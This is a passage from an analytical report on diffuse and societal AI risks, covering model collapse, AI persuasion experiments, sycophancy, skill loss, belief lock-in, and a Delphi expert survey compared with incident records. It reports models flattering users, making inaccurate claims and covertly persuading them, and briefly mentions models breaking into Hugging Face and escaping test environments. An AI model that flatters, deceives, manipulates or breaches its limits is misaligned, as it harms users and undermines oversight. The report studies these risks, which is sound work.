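Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which 20 companies each interview the top quarter of the same applicants. If the companies ranked people at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each company used a randomly chosen AI model, about 20% got none. Part of this overlap could be legitimate, since 20 perfect judges would all pick the same quarter and reject the other 75%. The worrying rejections are those caused by a mistake the models share, and the 20% figure doesn't show how many there are.

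Shared errors can also turn an ordinary risk into a tail risk. Suppose a company makes 1,000 decisions a quarter, and 5% of them are wrong for unrelated reasons. It will average 50 mistakes a quarter, with a standard deviation of about 7. An AI system then reduces the error rate to 3%, but everyone now relies on the same advice, and the correlation between errors rises to 0.1. A manager who looks only at the average will see an improvement, because it falls to 30 mistakes, but the standard deviation rises to 54, so some quarters will have more than 100.

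In *The Flattening*, an essay for a student prize at Cambridge, Hatmi (2026) argues that productivity gains can conceal tail risk. The main results come from a simulated organization of 200 employees, not company data. In the simulation, AI reduces average errors by 38% and increases productivity by 54%, but worst-case quarterly losses rise by 56%. Hatmi assumes, based on failure rates for IT projects, that 8% of quarters are crises in which the AI becomes less reliable just as an outside shock arrives. This assumption builds much of the bad tail into the model. Hatmi calls the exercise a stress test, not a forecast, and accepts that the link between varied thinking and varied errors is inferred from laboratory experiments.

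Spiro tested whether people absorb AI's errors by examining 179 questions on Metaculus, a forecasting website, that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT. Forecasts moved toward the models' answers, but no more than one would expect from people learning the truth. This is weak reassurance, because the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an influence of the size it estimated, and because Metaculus users were much more accurate than the models and had little reason to copy them.

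### Narrower ideas and more uniform writing

In an influential experiment published in 2024, Doshi and Hauser found that people who received ideas from a model wrote better stories, but the stories were more alike (recounted in *How Did Writing Change At CHI?*, 2026).

In a preregistered experiment, *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate or sustain* (2026) compared people who wrote metaphors without AI, used AI-generated ideas, or had AI polish their own ideas. AI-generated ideas narrowed the range of metaphors across the group, while polishing did not. Individual writers generally got higher ratings when AI supplied the ideas, so each had a reason to accept help that made the group's work more uniform. When AI personas built from the participants' real backgrounds replaced the writers, every simulated group produced less variety than every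 human group.

*How Did Writing Change At CHI?* also describes a study in which Sourati and others analyzed 880,000 texts and found that AI made the writing simpler and more uniform but left the core content the same.

A bolder claim is that all the leading models have converged on the same few ideas. Jiang and colleagues called this the "Artificial Hivemind" in 2025. In their best-known example, they asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and reported that the answers formed two main clusters, one describing time as a river and the other as a weaver.

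Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the exercise with 15 newer models. Of 750 answers, 80.5% compared time to a river, but the answers also included more than 30 other comparisons. They also found a problem with the wider measurements, in which Jiang and colleagues treated a similarity score above 0.8 as a sign of convergence. Among pairs that expressed different ideas in answer to the same prompt, 20–32% also scored above 0.8. The original pairs did so two to three times as often, so this problem does not explain all of the measured convergence.

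The more serious gap is that nobody asked people the same questions. "Time is a river" is an old comparison, and people might use it often too. Experiments with a human comparison group, such as the one on metaphors, are therefore much better evidence that AI narrows what people produce. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the prompt reliably increased variety, which suggests that some of the narrowing is easy to reverse. But people have to notice it first, and a writer who sees only one good metaphor can't know that thousands of others received the same one.

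### Models trained on other models' output

As AI-generated text fills the internet, developers may train new models on the output of old ones. Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that doing this repeatedly can degrade a model, an effect known as model collapse. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), they distinguished an early stage, in which the model loses information about rare cases in the data (the tails), from a late stage, in which its output becomes narrow and no longer resembles the original data.

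A toy model shows why the tails go first. Start with a normal distribution, draw n samples from it, and fit a new normal distribution to them by maximum likelihood. The fitted variance is the average squared distance of the samples from their own mean. Samples always lie a little closer to their own mean than to the true one, so the expected variance is only (n − 1)/n of the original. Now throw the samples away, draw n new ones from the fitted distribution, and repeat. After k rounds:

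expected variance = ((n − 1)/n)ᵏ × original variance

With 100 samples per round, about 37% of the variance (0.99¹⁰⁰) remains after 100 rounds. Suppose a run ends with exactly that variance and its center hasn't moved. The share of values more than one original standard deviation from the center falls from 32% to 10%. Values more than three original standard deviations away become almost 4,000 times rarer, going from one in 370 draws to about one in 1.4 million. In a language model, these very unusual values might correspond to a minority dialect or an uncommon disease.

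The average of 37% also understates the typical loss, because a few runs that keep far more variance pull it up. The median run keeps only about 13% of its original variance. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) finds that biased estimates speed up collapse, and the maximum-likelihood estimate of variance, which divides by n, is biased. Dividing by n − 1 instead would remove the bias and keep the average at 100%, but the median run would still fall to about 36%.

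All this depends on throwing away the old data. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) stresses the difference between replacing data in each round and accumulating it. In the toy model, suppose each round keeps every earlier sample, including the original 100, and adds 100 new ones:

| Rounds of fitting | Variance left if data are replaced | Variance left if data accumulate | Original share of accumulated data |
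|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 98% | 10% |
| 100 | 37% | 98% | 1% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 98% | 0.2% |

The original data largely prevent the collapse even after they become a tiny fraction of the total. Each new batch has less influence than the last, so the errors stop compounding.

Accumulation doesn't always prevent collapse in more complicated models. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that it works for sufficiently well-behaved models but that others can still collapse badly. *Context Collapse* cites a result in which as little as 0.1% synthetic data stopped a model from improving as it received more data. This is less harmful than collapse, because a model that stops improving can still be useful. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) finds that when developers keep collecting real data, giving the new data a minimum weight effectively prevents collapse.

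A dramatic collapse is unlikely because a developer would have to discard its archives to reproduce the worst case. Archives preserve rare knowledge from before chatbots, but a subtler loss is still possible because they can't supply the rare knowledge people have produced since, and people used AI to write much of the newer "human" text.

### Persuasion

In the largest experiments on AI persuasion, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*) asked 76,977 adults in the UK to rate a political statement from 0 to 100, talk with one of 19 models, and rate the statement again. Compared with a control group, the average persuasive conversation moved opinions by 9.4 points, and the researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of methods would move them by 15.9. A month after talking with GPT-4o, people retained 36–42% of the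 change.

Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point. Filling the conversation with factual claims worked much better, but in the most persuasive conditions, about 30% of the models' claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. AI moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and length, it no longer had an advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching.

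In all these experiments, researchers paid people to discuss politics with a chatbot. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when people choose their own topics. They randomly assigned 3,160 registered US voters to different versions of a chatbot they had built. For eight weeks, one version quietly argued against each user's position on universal basic income (a regular payment from the government to everyone) whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other voters used an ordinary version, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

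The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. In a vote on basic income, these effects would equal shifts of about 1 and 21 percentage points. One reason for the gap is that there were few chances to persuade. After five weeks, only a third of users in the hidden-persuasion group had seen basic income mentioned, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics, which raised the share to 60%. But even if the entire effect came from that 60%, it would average only about 0.06 standard deviations per person, so a passing remark evidently also persuades much less than a full argument.

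This is the best evidence against the fear that a company could quietly change its users' politics. But it covers one issue over eight weeks, and a small effect could still matter. A 1-point change among 50 million voters would be 500,000 votes, and no individual would notice anything odd. The estimate's 95% confidence interval runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so it doesn't establish even a change that small.

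Velez and colleagues argue that a company would have to persuade people openly to have much effect, and that regulators and customers could spot this more easily. Warning people about persuasion also helps them resist it. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,500 people in the UK in which a chatbot was less persuasive when participants knew it was trying to persuade them.

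Most of this research concerns opinions on policy, which people change fairly often, and there is less evidence on deeper values. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that people's moral judgments moved in the direction a chatbot argued for, and that this effect, measured against a neutral chatbot, was still present two weeks later. The study had only about 50 participants, so it needs to be repeated before anyone relies on it.

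### Flattery

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its users, can occur whenever someone asks for advice, so it has more opportunities to arise than hidden persuasion does. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The models were also given 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were wrong in a dispute. They took the poster's side in 51% of cases, although Reddit users had judged every one of these posters to be in the wrong.

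Cheng and colleagues measured the effect on people in three experiments with a total of 2,405 participants. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with either a sycophantic model or one that was more willing to disagree. Those who talked with the sycophantic model rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. In another experiment, telling people that the advice came from an AI rather than a person made no significant difference, so the kind of label that weakens persuasion may not help here.

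These numbers have limits. The researchers measured what people intended after one conversation, not whether they later apologized. They compared the AI with a less agreeable one, but in real life the alternative might be a friend who also takes your side. In a preprint with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) also note that their human answers, from Reddit and professional advice columnists, probably reflect American norms. A model that looks too forgiving by that standard might seem normal elsewhere.

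In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analyzed 1.5 million ordinary conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that a user might come away with a distorted view of reality, adopt value judgments that weren't their own, or act against their values. Severe potential for a distorted view of reality was the most common of the three. It appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000, but in a widely used service that is still many conversations. The researchers usually couldn't see what users did next, so most of these are cases of potential rather than confirmed harm. In some, however, users sent messages that Claude had written for them and later regretted it, saying things such as "it wasn't me".

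Users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for such harm higher than average. If developers train models on those ratings, they may reward the behavior that causes the harm, and companies will not detect the problem by monitoring customer satisfaction.

### Skills that people stop using

People who rely on AI may lose the ability to notice its mistakes. Hatmi cites research by Shaw and Nave in which 1,372 people followed an AI's recommendations about 80% of the time even when the recommendations were wrong. Correct advice raised accuracy by 25 percentage points and wrong advice lowered it by 14. By those figures, relying on the AI improves accuracy on average if it is right more than about 36% of the time. Deferring to a good model is therefore sensible on average, which makes the habit hard to recognize as a problem.

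That experiment measured trust, not lost skill. As evidence of lost skill, Hatmi cites a 2025 study at several hospitals of endoscopists, doctors who examine the inside of the body with a camera. After working with AI support, they performed worse without it. The study was observational, so other changes at the hospitals might explain some of the decline. A study of one medical specialty is also limited evidence about a whole society.

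Sharma and colleagues raise the more basic objection that losing a skill isn't always harmful. Few people mind that sailors with satellite navigation can no longer steer by the stars. In their view, the loss becomes harmful when people need the skill to see the world accurately, judge what matters to them or act on their values. In the earlier hospital case, a doctor needs to recognize a tenfold overdose only when the assistant gets the dose wrong, so no one could tell from the other 99,999 answers that the doctor had lost that ability.

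### Could present beliefs become permanent?

Models and people learn from each other, and Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that this loop could entrench current beliefs, including false ones. A user tells a chatbot what they think, and developers later train the model on such conversations. The model then repeats the belief to the user, who treats it as independent confirmation and becomes more confident. Developers then train the next model on conversations that reflect this greater confidence.

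Their mathematical model has one AI and N − 1 people who are all trying to estimate the same quantity. The AI gives each person's opinion a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the AI's opinion a weight of λ₂, where 1 means trusting it as much as their own. The group fails to reach the truth if:

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

With 100 people and both weights at 0.1, the product is exactly 1, so even slightly more trust is enough. Everyone keeps making honest, unbiased measurements, but the group counts its early errors repeatedly until new evidence can't outweigh them. The theorem establishes only that the group won't settle on the exact truth, so the final answer could still be close. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people may give less weight to each opinion in a larger group, and that fact-checking pulls beliefs back toward the truth.

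They then simulated 100 people who repeatedly consulted an AI authority about four controversial topics. On every topic, opinions converged near one end of the scale. But the same small model, GPT-4.1-nano, played the authority and all 100 people, and copies of one model don't represent 100 independent people well.

The real-world evidence comes from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. Qiu and colleagues measured the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages. Over about a year, variety fell among users of GPT-4 and rose among users of GPT-3.5. It turned downward at each of three dates when a new version replaced an old one, as expected from a feedback loop. When they followed the most active 1% of users individually, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety, but only two of the results were statistically significant. The drops could also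 have occurred because new versions changed what people used the chatbot for, and the researchers say they aren't certain of the cause.

Spiro's data do not support the hypothesis. Before ChatGPT, people's forecasting errors already varied across topics in much the same way as the models' errors, and the resemblance weakened afterward. With only five topics to compare, this could easily be chance.

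### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes a broader possibility in which people slowly lose influence over the economy and other institutions because AI does more of the work. This could happen without any AI seizing power. In one version, the economy grows quickly while human workers' share of income falls toward zero. People may still get richer through investments or government payments, but they make fewer of the decisions, and economic activity gradually stops serving human needs. In Kasirzadeh's terms, this would be an accumulative risk.

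Sharma and colleagues suggest how this kind of unnoticed change could begin before AI replaces anyone. Suppose a team of people and AI produces advertising, news or policy advice more cheaply than people alone, but its work reflects the team members' values less faithfully. If customers choose the team anyway, a growing share of important work will reflect values that nobody on the team would have chosen.

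This is an argument about where present trends might lead, and no experiment has tested it as a whole. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls for a formal framework that defines gradual disempowerment, and warns that people might not detect the loss of control until it had happened. Without a definition, it is hard to say what evidence would count against the idea. For example, a prosperous decade would be consistent both with gradual disempowerment and with AI simply being useful.

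### Why these effects are hard to classify as risks

The insurers' model from the first section relies on counting harmful events, but most of the effects described here don't occur as separate events. Nobody can identify the day a language lost some of its variety or the conversation that made a user less willing to apologize. A regulator could instead track a rate of change, such as the yearly fall in doctors' unaided accuracy, but would need to know what the rate would have been without AI.

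That baseline is often missing. Jo and colleagues prove that for any pattern of agreement between models, some set of assumptions makes the models look independent, so researchers can't tell from the data alone whether the models agree too much. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, the control group also used a chatbot for eight weeks, so the comparison measures the added effect of deliberate persuasion but not how an ordinary chatbot changes everyone's opinions. As more people use AI, it will become harder to find a group that it hasn't influenced.

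People could measure the change perfectly and still disagree about whether it is harmful. If accurate facts persuade someone to support a basic income, the policy's supporters will see that as learning, though its opponents may see it as damage. Losing diversity of opinion isn't always bad either. Qiu and colleagues give acceptance of slavery as an example of a harmful belief that a society could lock in, but a society also loses some diversity of opinion when it comes to agree that slavery is wrong.

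Sharma and colleagues ask whether people's judgments and actions fit their own values, which avoids having to decide which values are right. This test works well for someone who sends an AI-written message and regrets it, but less well for someone whose values have changed over several years. That person may feel no regret because they now judge the change by their new values.

A regulator could avoid part of this problem by judging how a change came about. It could check whether a chatbot made false claims or hid an attempt to persuade, without deciding whether a basic income is a good idea. But this test would miss unintended changes, such as a gradual loss of skill or a narrowing of ideas, because every answer may have been honest and useful.

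## Which risks do experts, incident records and the public put first?

A regulator with a limited budget may have to choose between studying doctors' loss of skill, helping fraud victims and preparing for an AI-designed virus. It could compare these dangers by asking experts how severe each could become or by counting the harms people have already reported, but the two methods produce very different lists.

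### How the experts rated each risk

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used a Delphi study to compare the 24 subdomains of Slattery and colleagues' taxonomy. Experts in a Delphi study answer the same questions anonymously over several rounds and see one another's reasons between rounds. The panel had 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds, which ran from September to November 2025. Panelists needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial publications. They rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

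For each risk, every panelist divided 100 points among five levels of severity. According to MIT FutureTech, the research group that ran the study with the University of Queensland, the question was how likely each level of harm was to occur over the next five years, up to 2030. The scale covered ten kinds of harm, including these three:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
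|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most minor violations |
| 2. Minor | Severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Breakdown of democratic institutions |
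| 5. Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse |

If a risk could cause several kinds of harm, panelists had to use the highest level that any of those harms reached. A $100 billion loss that killed nobody would be catastrophic, but 900,000 deaths would be only "severe" unless another kind of harm reached the top level. A $50 billion loss has no level because Saeri and colleagues raised the catastrophic threshold from $10 billion without changing the level below. They raised it because some risks already cause more than $10 billion in damage every year.

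The panel gave these five risks the highest average severity, assuming that governments and companies add no new safeguards:

| Risk | Average severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | 95% interval | Chance with practical safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
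| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

"Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people deliberately using AI to cause harm. "Dangerous capabilities" covers what the systems can do, whether the harm comes from misuse, an accident or a model acting against human goals. "False information" covers only errors that AI spreads inadvertently, because deliberate disinformation has its own category.

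The order within the table means very little, because only 0.05 of a point separates first place from fifth and most of the intervals overlap heavily. The intervals show only how much the panel's average might have changed with a different sample of similar experts, so a narrow one would not mean that the experts were right.

Average severity can also be the same for risks with different chances of catastrophe, so the chance of catastrophe is the more useful column for tail risks. Dangerous capabilities and competition both score 3.49, but the panel thought dangerous capabilities about five percentage points more likely to cause catastrophe. In a more extreme example, a risk certain to cause level 3 harm would have the same average as one with equal chances of level 1 and level 5 harm. If level 3 meant a $10 million loss and level 5 a $100 billion loss, the expected loss from the second risk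 would be about 5,000 times as large.

Eighteen of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, including AI systems pursuing goals that conflict with human ones (about 17%) and governance failures (about 14%).

### What safeguards would change

Panelists repeated the exercise assuming that governments and companies make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks. The average severity rating fell for every risk, by 0.36 to 0.53 points. The estimated chance of catastrophe from AI systems with conflicting goals fell to 9%.

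Five risks stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). The last two had not been in the original top five. A regulator would therefore get a different list by asking what ordinary policy would leave unsolved than by asking what is most dangerous now. Panelists gave structural reasons for some of these results. One wrote that the companies developing AI are often best placed to capture its benefits, and that technical measures alone can't easily reverse this.

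The comparison is rough because Saeri and colleagues deliberately left the safeguards undefined, so one panelist may have imagined a few voluntary standards and another strict licensing. Risks that started higher also had more room to fall, so a large drop doesn't prove that a risk is easy to reduce. Saeri and colleagues did not ask which measures would work or what they would cost.

The estimate for environmental harm is an average from only 34 raters, and an average is a poor summary of a divided panel. If four of them had been certain of a catastrophe and the other 30 had ruled it out, the average would have been 12%, the same as if everyone had answered 12%. Saeri and colleagues report that experts disagreed most about the extremes and differed sharply on the probability of catastrophe.

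### What worried the experts most

In a separate question, all panelists could choose up to three risks that concerned them most, including risks outside their own fields. They most often chose weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%), concentration of power (23.5%), deliberate disinformation and influence (22.1%), loss of consensus reality (21.6%) and dangerous capabilities (21.6%). "Loss of consensus reality" means that personalized AI misinformation leaves people without a shared set of facts.

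Only slightly more than a quarter of the panel chose the most popular answer, about twice the 12.5% expected if members had picked three of the 24 risks at random. Overreliance on AI ranked 8th as a concern but 20th by severity, perhaps because people worry about harms that the severity scale doesn't capture well.

Neither fraud nor lack of robustness (the category that best fits the hospital assistant's wrong dose) reached the top five on either list. Both can do great damage through many separate cases, but a panelist who thinks of a typical fraud or error will not think of a million deaths.

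The boundary between categories may also have confused some panelists. One entered the number for weapons and cyberattacks among their main concerns but explained the choice by citing phishing, voice cloning and fraud. Phishing can be part of a cyberattack, so the choice may not be a mistake.

### Can the percentages be taken literally?

If 18 risks each had an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one by 2030 would be:

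1 − 0.9¹⁸ = 85%

With practical safeguards, the same calculation gives about 80%, but few people planning for 2030 act as if they believe either number. The 80% figure uses the panel's estimates for the five risks above 10% and the minimum of 5% for the other 19.

The risks are not independent. Suppose competition leads a company to release an unsafe model, regulators fail to stop it, and a terrorist uses it to make a biological weapon. That one disaster would count under competition, governance failure, dangerous capabilities, and weapons. Peter Slattery, who worked on both the taxonomy and the Delphi study, calls competition "an instrumental risk that creates other risks" in Burnham's *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*.

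Overlap of this kind could greatly reduce the total. With eighteen risks at 10% each, an average of 1.8 would end in catastrophe. If each catastrophe counted under six headings, there would be only 0.3 catastrophes on average. Even with overlap, the panel's figures together imply at least a 21.5% chance of one or more catastrophes, because that is the figure for dangerous capabilities alone.

Saeri and colleagues did not ask about the combined probability, and they warn readers not to infer a high one. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) repeats the warning against combining the figures into a single total. Even so, estimates that are hard to believe when combined should make readers more cautious about each one. Different experts rated different risks, so nobody had to check whether the estimates made sense together.

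Another explanation is that "catastrophic" covered less dramatic outcomes than the word suggests. The question did not specify whether a $100 billion loss had to come from one event or could build up over five years. One panelist, writing about discrimination by AI systems, doubted that practical safeguards could keep the cost below $20 billion a year. Five years at that rate would reach the catastrophic threshold without any sudden disaster. At the 2025 rate, losses from all internet crime reported to the FBI would also pass $100 billion in five years, though the losses victims linked to AI would total only about $4.5 billion.

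The baseline was unclear too. A panelist asked whether the study meant all the harm a system does or only the harm beyond what would have happened without it. Their example was a statistical formula that overestimates kidney function in some groups of patients, who therefore miss out on transplants. If the alternative were an expensive blood test that their insurance doesn't cover, removing the formula might not save them. Experts who agreed on the facts but used different baselines could rate this harm very differently.

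### How far to trust the panel

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems. They describe the figures as averages of what experts believe, "rather than calibrated real-world frequencies", and say that small changes in the scale could move a risk across the 10% line. Their experts specialize in AI risk and have no established record of accurate forecasts. People who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than their colleagues, and each expert rated the subjects they had chosen to work on. Of the panelists whose region the study recorded, 79% were from Europe or North America.

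These caveats complicate the study's strongest conclusion. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* argues that most established frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable" and require action. That is true of a measured failure rate for a dam or a reactor, but it is less clear what a regulator should do with a 10% figure that the researchers describe as a reference level for comparing answers. The case for action doesn't depend on the exact figure, though, because even if the panel were ten times too pessimistic, a 1% chance of a million deaths would still justify considerable effort.

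Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the research and reviewed its design but, according to Saeri and colleagues, did not influence the collection, analysis or reporting of the data. Two of the paper's 188 authors work at the bank. Many of the authors also served on the 272-member panel, but even if both bank employees did, two panelists could hardly have changed the main results.

The age of the ratings is a bigger limitation, because the final round ended five months before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and eight months before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. One panelist wrote that AI tools were not yet advanced enough to create their own goals, a claim that became harder to defend after the break-in. The ratings for cyberattacks and for AI systems with conflicting goals are probably the most out of date.

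### What forecasters expect

Forecasting tournaments offer a partial check on the panel's estimates because they include people who have forecast other questions well. Saeri and colleagues cite one in which forecasters put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%. Tournament estimates of the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%, far below the panel's.

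Much of this gap could come from the definitions. At least one of the tournaments counted only events that killed 800 million people, a threshold 800 times as high as the panel's. In many heavy-tailed distributions, the chance of more than x deaths is roughly proportional to x^(−α), where a smaller α means a heavier tail. Starting from a 10% chance of more than a million deaths, the chance of more than 800 million would be:

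- 0.35% if α is 0.5 (10% ÷ 800^0.5)
- 0.01% if α is 1 (10% ÷ 800)

These figures match the two ends of the tournament range, so the panel and the forecasters may disagree less than they appear to. The match is partly luck and assumes that the panel's 10% refers to deaths. Much of that 10% may refer to financial or political harm, in which case the two groups would still disagree about deaths. That would fit earlier research, in which specialists often gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than the best general forecasters did.

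Saeri and colleagues also say that their results agree with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude". This is a weak test, since any estimate between 1% and 100% is within an order of magnitude of 10%. They cite a question on the forecasting website Metaculus about whether AI will cause 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses. Its threshold for deaths is a thousandth of the panel's, and its threshold for losses is twice the panel's. One question also isn't enough to check 24 separate ratings.

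### What the incident records contain

Incident records, by contrast, are based on reported incidents rather than forecasts. When Li and colleagues sorted 499 generative AI incidents, the most common specific harms were impersonation or identity theft (108 cases), political manipulation (95), violations of copyright and similar rights (69) and the spread of false beliefs (68). Many of the impersonation cases involved deepfakes (realistic fake images, recordings or videos of real people). In several, criminals imitated company executives to steal money.

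Malicious use contributed to 198 incidents, or 40%. The next most common failures were problems with how developers collected and used data (86), undisclosed or unwelcome use (80) and hallucination (56). An incident could involve more than one failure. For example, a lawyer submits invented cases to a court when the model produces false information and the lawyer fails to check it, so preventing either failure would prevent the harm.

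Catastrophes are absent, and even ordinary deaths are rare, with five cases of loss of life. The contrast with the Delphi panel is large:

| Danger | Saeri and colleagues' panel | Li and colleagues' incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 21% chance of catastrophe, together with weapons | 11 cases |
| Environmental harm | 12% chance, even with safeguards | 2 cases |
| Unemployment | 11% chance, even with safeguards, together with inequality | 1 case of job loss |
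| Political manipulation | Third-highest concern | 95 cases |
| Impersonation | Part of fraud, outside both top fives | 108 cases |

The two methods' results agree most clearly on political manipulation, so it is a fairly safe choice for a regulator who wants a priority backed by both.

The counts depend partly on the researchers' judgment. Two researchers coded most of the incidents independently and settled their disagreements by discussion. They recorded at most two harms per incident, keeping the most severe. When a report didn't make clear whether anyone had suffered harm, they assumed the worst case. For example, when a chatbot persuaded a woman to have her dog put down, they coded the incident as if the decision had been wrong.

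Li and colleagues disclose that Meta paid for part of the work. The funding does not seem to have protected Meta's interests, since the company releases open-weight models and the study criticizes rules that favor open development. In every case where the researchers could identify the tool used to make fake nude images, it was built on an open model such as Stable Diffusion.

### Who gets hurt

Most of the incidents harmed people who had not used the AI. In the group of harms that includes impersonation and copyright, all but one case affected outsiders. Damage to reputation was the exception, more often affecting the people or organizations using or providing the system. Hallucination was the most common cause of harm to users.

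The Delphi panel only partly agrees. It rated members of the public affected by AI as highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly all the risks, but it gave users almost the same rating. Li and colleagues suggest that users may bear most of the cumulative damage, such as weaker critical thinking, addiction and isolation. A database of single events is unlikely to record such slow harms. This may explain why the incident records differ from the panel's ratings, and it would mean that the records understate the risk to users.

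Both studies find that the people exposed to harm have little power to prevent it. The panel gave general-purpose developers and governments the greatest responsibility for nearly every risk, and rated providers of computing power and data the least vulnerable. Li and colleagues argue that developers have little reason to protect people who are not their customers, so outside bodies need to provide incentives or enforcement. This is one of the better-supported conclusions in either study because it doesn't depend on exact probabilities.

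### What the public notices

Neither study asked the public to rank the risks. Incident databases indirectly show what people notice, because a harm enters them only after someone recognizes it, connects it with AI and reports it. Li and colleagues think sensational or familiar harms, such as deepfake impersonation, may be overreported.

Differences in reporting could easily reverse the order. If one in 100 harmful impersonations reached a database, but only one in 10,000 cases of undisclosed AI use did, the 108 recorded impersonations would represent about 10,800 real ones, while the 80 recorded cases of undisclosed use would represent about 800,000. Nobody knows the true reporting rates, so the counts help identify which harms exist but can't reliably show how common they are.

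People may also miss a harm because they don't know what the technology can do. A Canadian lawyer who cited invented cases in a divorce dispute said she hadn't realized that ChatGPT could make things up. Li and colleagues recommend basic education about AI for this reason. Safety labels on AI products would help less, since the victim of a deepfake is unlikely to see the label on the tool that made it.

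Some dramatic cases have real effects, such as the AI-generated picture of an explosion at the Pentagon that briefly moved the US stock market in 2023. But such cases attract more press coverage than a developer's careless data collection does. Companies have no general duty to publish the faults they find during design and testing, so the public mainly sees what goes wrong afterward.

### Why neither list can settle the order

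The panel's ranking is based on estimates of how bad each risk could become by 2030, whereas the databases' ranking is based on incidents people have noticed so far. An engineered pandemic can therefore rank high on the panel's list without appearing in any database.

As with system B, a record without catastrophes is weak evidence that the risk is low. If the risk had been 10% over the five years from the end of 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, there would have been a 94% chance of no catastrophe in the first three years. If it had been 21.5%, the chance would have been 86%. The risk may also have been lower in those years because the models were weaker.

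Waiting until 2030 may not help much either, because the correlation that makes the panel's figures easier to believe also makes them harder to test. If the 18 risks were independent, the chance of no catastrophe by then would be 15% at a probability of 10% each and 83% at 1% each, so a clean record would be strong evidence for the lower estimate. If the risks all depended on the same causes, so that every catastrophe happened or none did, those chances would be 90% and 99%, and a clean record would barely favor the lower estimate.

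People could test narrower forecasts much sooner. A panel could estimate next year's losses from voice-cloning fraud, the number of hospitals that an AI-assisted attack will shut down, or how often a new model will leave its test environment. Those events happen often enough to show which experts are well calibrated, meaning that events they call 10% likely happen about 10% of the time. Good results would give a regulator some reason to trust one expert's estimate more than another's, though they would not prove that the same experts are right about a million deaths.

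## When does ranking risks by likelihood and severity mislead?

Even a regulator who trusted every expert's estimate of likelihood and severity would still have to decide which risks to address first. Comparing how much harm the money would prevent is more careful than the standard advice, which is to start with the largest expected harm. Suppose a type of fraud causes $100 million of expected harm a year, and a $1 million program would prevent 1% of it. A fault in medical software causes $20 million, and $1 million would prevent half of that. Spending the $1 million on the software would prevent ten times as much harm, even though the fraud is the bigger problem.

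Klinke and Renn (2006) write in *Systemic Risks as Challenge for Policy Making in Risk Governance* that probability multiplied by damage is close to the real threat for "normal" risks, which have little statistical uncertainty, low potential for catastrophe and reversible damage. Card fraud fits that description well, but many of the AI risks that worry regulators do not. Regulators can rank even normal risks in the wrong order if they use rough categories instead of numbers.

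### Risk matrices

Many organizations rate risks with a risk matrix instead of multiplying likelihood by severity. The matrix is a grid with likelihood on one axis and severity on the other, and each cell has a rating such as low, medium or high. Cox (2008) showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* that these ratings can put risks in the wrong order.

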